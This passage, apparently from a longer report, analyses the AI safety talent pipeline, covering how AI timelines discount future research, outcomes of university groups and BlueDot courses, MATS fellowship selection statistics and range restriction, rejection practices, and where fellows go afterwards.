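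Programs also take time to build. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, imagined someone starting a local group. The organiser needs two years to develop good activities and two more to scale them up, and then runs the group for five years. Members take five years to become capable researchers and then do five years of research, for a total of 19 years. At CAIS's discount, the first research from the fully developed group, in year 9, would be worth about 13% of research today, and the last would be worth less than 2%.

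Leong's figure of five years for training may be too pessimistic. One reader had the impression that many leading safety researchers did useful work almost immediately, or after about a year. If so, a program that picks such people loses much less to delay than the example suggests.

### AI timelines

A steady discount reduces the value of later research gradually, but AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability) could imply a much sharper drop. If AI systems take over most research on a certain date, people who become researchers after that date may have little left to contribute.

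Forecasts of that date changed a lot during 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group's forecasters, had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

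In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected this system to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI's contribution. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%.

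These dates leave little time for a conventional pipeline. A student who began an introductory course in January 2027 might need more than a year to reach a first fellowship, so she would probably start her first job in the second half of 2028. A first-year undergraduate who planned on a PhD would finish it in the mid-2030s.

If human research has no value once AI surpasses the top experts, the November forecasts imply a 35–65% chance that someone who starts work in January 2028 will already be too late. CAIS's discount would reduce the value of work that begins then by only about 20%. Assuming that human research becomes worthless is extreme, since people might still be needed to check the research AI systems produce or decide what those systems should work on. But even a milder assumption would reduce the value of undergraduate courses much more than that of programs that retrain experienced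 researchers in a few months.

In a comment on Leong's post, Thomas Woodside said he expected recruiting undergraduates to "not matter at all" if artificial general intelligence was five years away, but thought outreach to policymakers, technology executives and working machine-learning researchers would work on a different timeline.

The November dates are also uncertain. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, said their modelling might contain errors, and used several methods whose central estimates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also called for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If governments or companies agreed to one, people now entering the pipeline would have more time to contribute.

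### Could later research be worth more?

The discount is based on the assumption that research is worth less the later it is done. Some people believe the reverse, because the most useful safety work may need more advanced models or ideas nobody has had yet. If research became 20% more valuable each year, work done in three years would be worth about 1.7 times as much as work done today, and a program for high-school students would look much better.

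Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argued that the best time to work on a risk depends on the kind of work. People see nearby problems more clearly than distant ones, so work on the details of a risk is better done when the risk is close. Work that sets a field's direction or helps it grow is more valuable early, because its effects have longer to build up. This includes field-building, although the research it leads to comes later. The argument supports starting a pipeline well before the critical period and weakens the case for starting one during it.

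A stronger version holds that most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time", just before or during the arrival of very powerful AI, when AI systems can do much of it. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* finds some logic in this view but suggests that it may reflect a lack of ideas about what to do now. How much early human work matters depends largely on how it combines with AI work. If people complete 10 units of research and AI later adds 1,000, the human part is about 1% of the total. If AI instead multiplies the work people have already done, halving that work halves the total.

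The later work may also not happen in time. *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* accepts that researchers in the final period will know more about how the technology works, but expects them to be severely short of time because of pressure to deploy it. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because capabilities work has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is weak evidence, since it came from about a week of thinking and a highly uncertain model, but the mechanism is plausible.

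*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* takes a middle position, arguing that people can start long-term research now and leave AI agents to finish it. This works only if the leaders of an AI company, or the agents they defer to, choose to continue the research, so the people who start it need credibility and a widely accepted case for it. Established researchers have an advantage here over someone who has just finished a first fellowship.

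In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends planning for deep uncertainty about AI timelines by supporting a portfolio of work instead of betting on one year. Suppose, for example, that human safety research is equally likely to stop mattering at the end of 2027, 2031 or 2041. An experienced engineer who switches to safety research in mid-2027 would contribute 0.5, 4.5 or 14.5 years, an average of 6.5. An undergraduate who starts research in January 2032 would contribute nothing in the first two cases and 10 years in the third, an average of 3.3. If the two are equally good researchers and no other discount applies, a program for undergraduates would have to cost about half as much per researcher as one for experienced engineers to be as good a use of money.

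## How many people go on from university groups and introductory courses?

University groups and introductory courses are the earliest stages where field-builders can count who stays and who leaves. BlueDot Impact did the fullest follow-up and found that about a third of the people it admitted to a 2022 course were working in AI safety two years later. The figures for student groups are rougher and mostly lower.

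### A year in a student group

The AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech, a large student group, has published figures for two academic years. Its main activity is an introductory course each term. Student groups usually call such a course a "fellowship", although it is unpaid and takes only a few hours a week. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (Yixiong and Parv) describes the 2024–25 version, in which groups of six to eight students met for 90 minutes a week and worked through a syllabus condensed from BlueDot's.

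In 2025–26 the group offered a technical course and a policy course. The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* gives the number of applicants for each:

| Course | Applied | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, autumn | 150 | about 58 | 39% |
| Policy, autumn | 94 | about 22 | 23% |
| Technical, spring | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| Policy, spring | 27 | 21 | 78% |

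The group ran out of room in the autumn, and its organisers think they missed several excellent applicants. By the end of a course, the technical classes had shrunk to about half their starting size and the policy classes to 85%. If all 169 people who won a place turned up at the start, about 100 were still coming at the end. Many participants had stopped doing the readings. One remedy is to have students read during the meeting. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a summary of views from 13 groups, reports that nine organisers supported this in a vote and two opposed it.

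Georgia Tech's organisers also held eight talks that year, and a typical spring talk drew about 45 people in person. They ran a reading group for graduate students, a workshop on AI security, and trips to Washington and to a conference in Berkeley. They now think one-to-one conversations are probably the tool that groups neglect most, and the leaders have about four a week with newcomers. One success was Parv, who became an organiser soon after coming to dinner, later did the Astra fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR.

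A new group does less. Lucy and Josh's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes the first year of the group they founded at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver after attending a three-day workshop in California in May 2024. About 50 people took part in its programs. In the autumn it ran four classes of an introductory course, a policy reading group that drew about five people a week, a discussion group and one talk. In the spring it added evening sessions on machine-learning engineering.

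Some groups also hold retreats, often for members only, and others send people to workshops elsewhere. Kairos (2026) expected to run six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November. It considers them the best way it knows to get people who have already heard about AI safety to work on it full-time.

Groups have had more trouble with research. Georgia Tech's organisers sorted course graduates into six project teams and mentored them, but they expect only two teams to produce something publishable. They then asked graduates to pick mentors from SPAR's project list and try a research sprint of a week or two, and nobody went on to an independent project. UBC's group organised two sprints. Nobody completed a project in the first, and only two people came to the second, held the week before final exams. Most organisers from the 13 groups preferred to refer members to outside programs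 such as SPAR and MATS, and to spend their own time on things only a local group can do.

### What became of the members

Yixiong and Parv estimate that fewer than 20% of the people who take Georgia Tech's introductory course become engaged members of the group, but that more than 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members took the course.

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative reports that more than 15 of its members won paid fellowships or full-time jobs in 2025–26. Fifteen would be 9% of the 169 people it admitted to courses that year, but some of those members may have joined in earlier years, so this isn't a conversion rate. The organisers also call 2025–26 an outlier year.

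At UBC, Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety. Seven is 14% of the 50 people in the group's programs, or under 5% of the 150 or more who joined its Slack workspace. They had hoped that within two years at least four people would be working in the field because of the group. Josh thinks the group contributed to at least some of the seven people's decisions to work in AI safety, but he had expected many more members to pursue such careers.

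Part of the disappointment came from a survey in the first and last sessions of the autumn course, which asked participants how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 to 3.69 out of 5, and the median stayed at 3.5. But 22 people answered the first time and only 16 the second. If the six missing people had given an average answer of about 2.7 at the start, their absence would explain the whole rise. The survey was anonymous, so the organisers couldn't check this by matching each person's first and last answers.

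People drop out of harder courses faster, though not everywhere. About 40 people joined Georgia Tech's groups for working through ARENA's engineering curriculum, but only two still work with the organisers, who have ended the program. A similar program at UBC had 15 participants and hardly any dropout, which its facilitator attributed mostly to luck and free dinners, but participants got only halfway through the first chapter in seven weeks. The facilitator believed that groups elsewhere, which met for twice as long each week, typically got halfway through the second.

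Kairos, which runs SPAR and supports student groups, had an AI agent search for past participants across its programs who now work full-time in AI safety, then checked each result by hand. It found about 80 people at what it calls core organisations, a count it considers conservative. Kairos had already trained more than 600 people by autumn 2025, so those 80 are at most about 13% of its participants. The figure doesn't separate student group members from SPAR participants.

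Estimates of how long people take to progress also differ. Kairos once expected its most promising participants to need one to three years to make a difference, and now expects five to nine months. In the program that supports group organisers, the shorter estimate applies to roughly the top 30% of participants. An organiser at the University of Chicago, commenting on Yixiong and Parv's post, estimated that a student with no research experience still needs three years or more to reach an organisation that does good research. Both estimates could be right, since Kairos is describing people who progress unusually fast, some of whom drop out of university to do so.

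### What groups cost and who supports them

By autumn 2025, Kairos had distributed more than $1.4 million in grants and was supporting nearly 100 groups. That averages about $14,000 a group, though the amounts surely vary a lot. When Kairos launched its Pathfinder Fellowship in July 2025, it said that each group joining would get an initial $500 and that the group's organisers would then draw up a budget with a mentor.

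Much of the money goes on food. UBC's group spent most of its budget on meals, at 10 to 13 Canadian dollars each. Dinner for its 32 autumn students would have cost 2,200 to 2,900 Canadian dollars if everyone had attended all seven sessions. Kairos' application form for experienced organisers, *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, also has categories for speakers, trips, computing power and marketing.

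If UBC's group cost the average $14,000 and its only result was its seven alumni in the field, it cost about $2,000 per person. That figure excludes the organisers' time, which may well be worth more than the money spent. At Harvard and MIT, a reading group of about 15 students became two large organisations within three months, but this took "mostly full-time attention from several organizers", according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*.

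Until 2025, most AI safety groups could apply for money directly to Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. It then closed its program and passed most of these groups to Kairos because it thought organisers needed more active support than it could give. Kairos pairs organisers with experienced mentors, and a partner nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, gives groups without their own legal entity a payment card with a spending limit. Kairos reports that the autumn 2025 round supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries.

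In 2026 Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to fund all its programs for two years. It plans to pay regional organisers who would each help several groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism still supports effective altruism groups, some of which also introduce students to AI safety.

The number of university AI safety groups has grown from almost none to nearly 100 within a few years, but many campuses still don't have one. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a 2026 project that Kairos funds, counts groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. It looks for students who could start one and tries to persuade them, because it believes that capable founders exist but have never considered the idea or are put off by the burden. A founder has to become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone, and the students best suited to this tend to be busy already. The project focuses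 on student groups partly because a university group was the most common career influence in a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks.

### Why groups fold

A student group loses about a quarter of its potential members every year. Its leaders have roughly four years to learn the job, little management experience, and a summer break that interrupts their work. *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* describes these problems in effective altruism groups, but they apply just as well to AI safety groups. When a leader graduates, the group can lose its contacts and its knowledge of how to run a course.

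Recruiting for research ability can make it harder for a student group to find new leaders. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, a former head of Oxford's group recalls that it had looked for strong technical students. Most of the candidates to lead it next were badly organised and thought research was more prestigious than running a group. The former head took the job mainly because nobody else seemed willing to, and felt stressed and behind for much of the year. The next handover went well, which the former head puts down to luck.

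A group can also lose organisers when its members succeed. Parv went from Georgia Tech to METR, which is the kind of outcome groups hope for, but the group lost an experienced organiser. Lucy spent the UBC group's second term on a fellowship in London, and the group coped because other members took over her work. Only one participant from UBC's autumn course wanted to teach in the spring. Both founders were in their final year, so they had to start looking for successors within months of launching the group.

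The usual advice is to prepare successors early. At Yale, the main organiser of the effective altruism group moves to an advisory role for the last year of university, so that a successor can learn the job while the previous organiser is still there to help. Yixiong and Parv recommend writing guides for every repeated task, keeping a directory of contacts, and recruiting first-year students, who will be at the university longer. These accounts come from people who know the groups well, but none includes a count of closures, so many groups could have started and then closed during the growth to nearly 100.

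### Who takes an introductory course, and who finishes

Introductory courses, which don't depend on one campus or one generation of students, have grown much faster than university groups. BlueDot began as reading groups in Cambridge in 2021. The timeline in BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024, and a total of more than 10,000 by 2026. By then BlueDot had 20 staff and had raised $71 million. Most people start with its course on AGI strategy, which covers where advanced AI is heading and its risks, before choosing a technical, governance or biosecurity course. Each takes 25 to 40 hours.

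In 2022 BlueDot struggled to find enough people to lead discussions and sent last-minute messages to its contacts. Reviewing the applications took two staff two weeks, and running the course took another three months of one person's time. BlueDot later automated most of this work and hired teaching fellows who each led between five and ten groups.

Two retrospectives from 2024 show how many participants stayed. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, compares that course with earlier ones:

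| Course | Attended session 8 | Submitted a project | Submitted a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | – | 17% | – |
| March 2024 | 71% | 36% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 28% |

Attendance fell slightly in June, perhaps because BlueDot had added a week, but the share of participants who submitted a project rose by 14 percentage points. BlueDot had kept people in the same group for the project stage, given them templates for the proposal and the write-up, shown them good examples and asked them to set weekly goals. Jones thinks these changes helped but isn't sure which ones mattered. To count as high-quality, a project had to be new, clearly written, useful to others and directly relevant to AI safety.

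In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones reports that working professionals attended an average of 7.6 sessions, undergraduates 5.9 and high-school students 4.5. PhD students were the most likely to produce a high-quality project (27%), and postdocs and professors were the least likely (6%). Some senior participants told BlueDot they skipped the project because they already did similar work in their jobs, so skipping it doesn't always mean a lack of commitment.

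The application process didn't predict well who would do well on the course. Among participants whose applications BlueDot had rated a "strong yes", 14% submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others. They were also no more likely to attend nearly every session, but discussion leaders singled them out as promising about twice as often (11% against 5%). These comparisons include only people BlueDot accepted, so they don't show how the rejected applicants would have done. But Jones looked up a few rejected applicants and found that some had entered AI safety or were seriously trying to. BlueDot probably should have accepted them.

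Results also varied with how participants found the course. About 60% of the applicants BlueDot accepted in March had been recommended the course by someone else. The average dropout rate was 17%, but it was 33% among people who came through LinkedIn advertisements, and none of that small group submitted a high-quality project. In June, BlueDot spent about £230 on LinkedIn advertising for each applicant it accepted from there, and about £345 for each one from Twitter. Reddit advertisements cost more than £1,500 per application and led to no acceptances.

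Charging a deposit is another way to reduce dropout. TARA, an in-person course in Australia, asked each participant for 150 Australian dollars and returned 165 to those who attended at least 10 of 14 sessions and finished a project. Nineteen people met both conditions, according to *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*.

### BlueDot's 2022 course

Finishing a course is only an early step toward a career in AI safety. BlueDot Impact followed up the people it admitted to its 2022 course on AI alignment. It had offered places to 342 of the 450 applicants (76%), and it judged from their application forms that only 18 of those 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety.

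Two years later, BlueDot searched each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent alumni a survey in January 2024. It concluded that 123 of the 342 were working roughly full-time in the field, which is 36%, though BlueDot's post gives 37%. Eighteen were already in the field at the start, and 105 of the other 324 (32%) had entered it. These rates cover everyone who received an offer, because BlueDot kept no reliable record in 2022 of who attended or did the readings.

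Twenty of the 105 newcomers had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already hoped to work in AI safety and had tentative plans. BlueDot says the course helped them find suitable jobs sooner and do them better. Both judgements are based partly on alumni's survey answers, and people often find it hard to know what they would have done otherwise.

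At roughly £440 a student, 342 students cost about £150,000. The cost of a success depends on which people count:

| Who counts as a success | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone working in the field in early 2024 | 123 | about £1,200 |
| People added since the course began | 105 | about £1,400 |
| People who had shown no interest before the course | 20 | about £7,500 |

The last figure is a minimum, because BlueDot credits the course with only "most" of the 20. If the true number is 15, each career cost about £10,000. However, this calculation gives no value to speeding up the other 85. All three figures also leave out what other organisations later spent on the same people, such as on fellowships.

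BlueDot seems to have defined AI safety work fairly broadly. The 123 alumni it counted would equal 11% of the September 2025 headcount of 1,100, taken more than a year and a half later, when the field had probably grown. BlueDot probably included people whose employers were missing from that headcount, though one course could have supplied that large a share. Relying on online profiles can also cause an undercount, since some people don't publish what they do.

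### Why today's rate may be different

With 342 people, chance could shift the 36% by about five percentage points either way. The larger problem is that the people on the 2022 course were unusual. They applied months before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, when few people had heard of the course or the field. Of the 105 who entered AI safety, 85 already wanted to. A course that advertises widely will attract more people who are merely curious, and they may drop out more often, as the LinkedIn participants did in March 2024.

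The field also couldn't employ graduates at that rate now. If 36% of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni worked in AI safety, that would be 3,600 people, more than three times the field's September 2025 headcount. BlueDot says that "100s" of the people it has trained since 2022 now work on making AI go well, which implies a rate below 10%. Many alumni took a course recently and have had much less than two years to find a job, so the rate may rise.

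Other changes favour today's students. BlueDot teaches better than it did in 2022, when the curriculum was a fixed reading list and the discussion plans were a few open questions. In 2022 it rejected 24% of applicants. It now rejects more than half of the applicants to its strategy course, according to BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*. It also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people changing careers, and graduates can apply to more fellowships.

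In late 2026, BlueDot Impact said that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. It didn't define an impactful role or say which courses the figure covers. The figure is a share of graduates, so it isn't comparable with the 2022 rate, which is a share of people offered a place. If about two-thirds of participants graduate, roughly the attendance rate late in the June 2024 course, 25% of graduates would be about 17% of participants. That is still hard to reconcile with "100s" out of 10,000, unless recent students are doing much better than earlier ones or many of the roles are outside the field.

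## Who gets into the research fellowships?

Most people who apply to a research fellowship don't get in. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reported that many programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Zurek also expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice the 1,100 people counted in the whole field in September 2025.

The acceptance rates come from research Zurek had not yet published, and it isn't clear which programs are in the total. MATS planned for 120 fellows in summer 2026, and Anthropic has had a little over 200 in its own program since early 2025. A total above 2,000 probably includes short or remote programs, and may count people twice if they do two fellowships in a year. The number of places is still growing. In 2026 MATS added an autumn cohort as part of a move to three cohorts a year.

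Even so, Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, including at least a few of the 15 to 20 in policy and governance, most of which had plenty of applicants. Too few applicants may meet the basic requirements, or selectors may overlook people who would have done well.

### Has it become harder to get in?

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first held open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2022 cohort had 31 fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*, so fewer than 100 people must have applied. By summer 2026, MATS had about four times as many places and more than 20 times as many applicants as in summer 2022.

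The recent trend is less clear, because the rate depends on who counts as an applicant. In 2025 it was 4.3% of everyone who completed the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The rate for summer 2026 was 5.7%, which is either a small rise from the first figure or a small fall from the second. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows completed applications rising from 1,454 to 2,210 over that year, but MATS reorganised its process during that time, so applicants may have had less to complete.

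A lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean a higher standard, since weaker applicants may account for much of the growth in applications. One of MATS's leaders has said that the bar rose with every cohort for four years. A critic replied that the typical fellow had become worse, because many could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because mentors may judge fellows against the rest of their cohort, and many newer mentors care more about research execution than about knowledge of the risks.

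Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, typically accepts about 3% of applicants. Its staff have guessed that the best applicants to programs like theirs have become more impressive, but that the bar for the last person admitted has barely moved in about two years, because the number of places has grown along with interest. Pivotal itself went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. A nearly unchanged bar is compatible with the steep fall at MATS, since much of that fall could have happened before 2024.

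### How MATS chose its summer 2026 cohort

The most detailed account of how a fellowship selects people is MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses covering five cohorts. The analyses carry no author's name, though they use application records and mentors' ratings that would have had to come from MATS. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these totals for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage | Share of all applicants |
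|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | – | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached mentors' review | 804 | 40.4% | 36.5% |
| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 64.6% | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 36.4% | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 66.7% | 5.7% |

MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a program of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, which fits the 126 offers. The applicant totals come only from the unsigned analyses.

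Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model then screened out the 212 people who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

The second stage removed 1,187 people, more than all the other stages together. Here a language model graded each application against a set of criteria. In the empirical track, by far the largest, MATS combined the grades like this:

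Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical grade, other software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS also multiplied the research grade by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the research on offer. Someone with equal grades on every part would therefore lose a fifth of their total if their experience was in a distant field. Relying on a model this much seems unusual. Zurek heard that people who run these programs are mostly sceptical of having AI review CVs, except to reject obvious mismatches.

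The remaining 804 people applied to particular mentors or research teams. Mentors and teams invited 519 of them to a test or interview and ranked 189 of those. MATS made offers to 126 of the 189 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

Mentors working on interpretability gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while those working on oversight and control (ways of supervising AI systems that people can't fully trust) preferred software engineering and soft skills. A single score is a compromise between these preferences, and one team could turn down an applicant who had the skills another wanted.

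About 6.4% of the people who chose the empirical track received an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. These rates are only a rough guide to how hard each track is to enter, because people who chose more than one track are counted in each, whichever one led to the offer.

### What do selection measures predict?

MATS's records make it possible to check whether the applicants who looked best also did best as fellows. In the three cohorts before summer 2026, applicants took a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal. Mentors later rated the fellows on their skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the test scores with both admission and the ratings:

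| Cohort | How well the test predicted admission (AUC) | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who got in had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. A useless test would have an AUC of 0.5, so this one predicted admission fairly well, as expected, because MATS used it to select people. But among the fellows, those with higher coding scores didn't tend to get better ratings.

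The rest of the application predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the test with education, relevant experience and, for cohorts 8 and 9, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence and publication record. Together these explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in cohort 7, 34% in cohort 8 and 26% in cohort 9. The analyst summarises this as less than 25%, but the figures for cohorts 8 and 9 are higher.

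Even 34% may be too high, because with about seven measures and 60 or so fellows, chance alone would appear to explain around 12% of the variation. No single measure was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, although publication record was the most consistent. The ratings are also a crude standard of success, because mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to rate them highly on all four. Much of what makes a fellowship go well, such as the choice of project or how well fellow and mentor get on, comes after the application.

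#### Why studying only the fellows is misleading

These comparisons leave out everyone MATS rejected, which can make a useful test look useless. Statisticians call this range restriction. If nearly everyone admitted scored high, their scores differ little, and other influences on performance easily hide how well the test predicts it.

A standard formula shows how large the effect can be. Let *r* be the correlation between test and performance among all applicants, and let *u* be the spread of scores among those admitted, divided by the spread among all applicants. If the program selects on the test alone, then:

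Correlation among those admitted = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Suppose the test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance, which would be very good, and the program admits the top 10% of scorers. If scores follow a bell curve, *u* is about 0.41, and the correlation among the people admitted falls to about 0.23. With only 70 fellows, a correlation that small could easily look like zero by chance.

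MATS didn't select on the coding test alone, so its fellows' scores varied more than they would have if it had. But selecting on other criteria as well creates a second distortion. Someone who got in despite a poor coding score probably had another strength, such as a good publication record, which may have earned them good ratings. Among fellows, low test scores would then go with high ability in other areas, and the correlation between scores and ratings could even become negative.

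The analyst recommends that MATS drop the coding test or give it less weight. Three cohorts in a row showed no benefit from using the test to choose between strong applicants. This doesn't show that the test is useless for identifying people who can't program well enough, because few of them became fellows. The analyst also believes that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork. The ratings support the claim about ranking, but they contain little information about the people MATS judged unlikely to succeed.

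The combined score from summer 2026 shows the same pattern. Its AUC for predicting which empirical applicants mentors would rank was 0.82 in the whole pool but 0.68 among those who reached mentors' review. The higher figure is partly circular, because MATS had used the score to decide which applicants mentors would see. Range restriction lowers the other figure, so the score's true AUC probably lies between the two.

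An outside test gave a weaker result. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran one of the summer 2026 teams and designed a five-hour engineering task for its applicants. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between task scores and MATS's combined score among the 87 people who completed the task. The margin of error runs from about −0.17 to 0.26, and all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection. The team turned down 80 of them after the task, but 29% of those 80 received a ranking from at least one mentor or team, so a rejection often reflects only one team's needs.

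The most direct way to avoid range restriction is to admit people across the whole range of scores and see how they do. For two years, Yale EA, a student group, looked for evidence that its interview scores predicted how engaged people would become after its introductory fellowship. It found none and then admitted everyone it interviewed. A reading course can admit everyone far more easily than a program that pays for each fellow's housing and research.

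### What happens to rejected applicants?

About 26% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, against 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some had probably gained skills or learned how to write a better application, and weaker candidates may not have tried again. The analyst attributes most of the gap to the stages before mentors' review, but among those who reached that review in the empirical track, mentors still ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of newcomers.

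Adding up rejections is misleading because people can apply more than once. MATS received about 7,000 completed applications over its last five cohorts, but from considerably fewer than 7,000 people. People also apply to several programs at once. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, Kane (2026) describes applying from South Africa to seven programs in the second half of 2025. Several rejected him before MATS accepted him in mid-November. He counts as a rejection in those programs' records, even though he stayed in the field. Estimating how many people fellowships turn away would require matching names across programs and following applicants for at least a year or two.

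Others become discouraged. In *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, someone who began moving into AI safety in March 2025 describes spending about seven months mainly on applications. They felt that this rewarded looking competent over being competent. The post advises others in that position to find a project they believe in and offer it specific help for free. Readers pointed out that people with children or debts can't easily do that. One suggested linking to the post in rejection letters, but another worried that applicants would take this as a request to do the work unpaid.

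Applicants who get no feedback find it harder to decide whether to continue. Of the 25 people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 18 were experienced professionals trying to enter the field, mostly through jobs. Most described spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and other preparation, and many applicants got little or no explanation when they were turned down. They couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill, had described their experience badly or had applied at the wrong time. These accounts don't show how common it is to give up, and people who have left the field are the least likely to write about it or volunteer for an interview.

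#### Better letters, referrals and shared lists

The easiest proposal to carry out is a more useful rejection letter. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* recommends that every program have at least two versions, and offers templates based on letters from 26 organisations. One tells people who narrowly missed a place that they were among the strongest applicants, and explains what the program values most. The other suggests a starting point for people who need much more preparation. Some programs already do more. ML4Good, which runs introductory bootcamps, has seven versions, including one that invites overqualified applicants to teach.

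Kane would like programs to write letters of recommendation for the strongest people they reject. In each letter, the program would describe the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, explain why it made no offer, and recommend that other programs fast-track the application. Writing a letter would take longer than sending a standard email, but it could save the next program from repeating the review. Kane suspects that only the largest programs, such as MATS, Astra and Anthropic's, could make the practice normal.

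Zurek suggests letting people who nearly got into one program go straight to the second round at another, or keeping a shared database of promising candidates who agree to be listed. Field-builders are already working on one, but they will have to comply with data protection law and persuade programs to trust one another's judgement.

The evidence from MATS gives programs some reason to be cautious about sharing lists of applicants who narrowly missed a place. If ranking strong applicants is largely guesswork, such a list will leave out many who were just as good. At present, an applicant whom one program misjudges gets a fresh assessment from the next. A shared list could make that less likely if reviewers began to treat a missing name as a bad sign.

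## Where do fellows go afterwards?

Most fellows seem to stay in AI safety, at least at first. The usual figure is 80%, but it relies on surveys that many alumni didn't answer and on a quick count from LinkedIn. The true share could be much lower, and no fellowship seems to have tracked how many of each cohort are still in the field two or three years later.

### A count from LinkedIn

The broadest evidence is in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, for which Christopher Clay reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles by hand. They covered current and former fellows of nine programs that Clay thought could lead straight to a job, including MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, the Talos Network (which trains people for European AI policy) and Tarbell (which trains journalists). About 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

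That percentage is much rougher than the rest of the dataset. Clay produced it quickly during a summer project, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to decide who counted as working in AI safety. When a reader asked how the project had defined AI safety work, Clay replied that there was no formal definition and it had involved "eyeballing it a bit". Clay added that MATS had found a similar proportion among its own alumni. But 218 of the 647 profiles, about a third, came from MATS, so the two figures aren't independent.

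The dataset also leaves out everyone who doesn't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay estimates it covers between a third and a half of all alumni. If it covers half, and 80% of those are in the field, the share of all alumni still in the field could be from 40% to 90%. If it covers a third, the range is 27% to 93%. People who have left AI safety have less reason to advertise a fellowship in it, so the missing alumni have probably stayed at a lower rate. One reader suggested that some senior people in the field also remove the fellowship from their profiles to avoid unwanted messages, but thought this was less common.

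In reply to another reader, Clay estimated that 4.5% of fellows, or about 30 people, now work for the companies building the most advanced AI, not counting those explicitly on safety teams. A fellow who joins a bank is only lost to the field, but one who helps make AI more powerful may add to the risks. The estimate doesn't show how many of the 30 do that kind of work.

### MATS's 2024 survey

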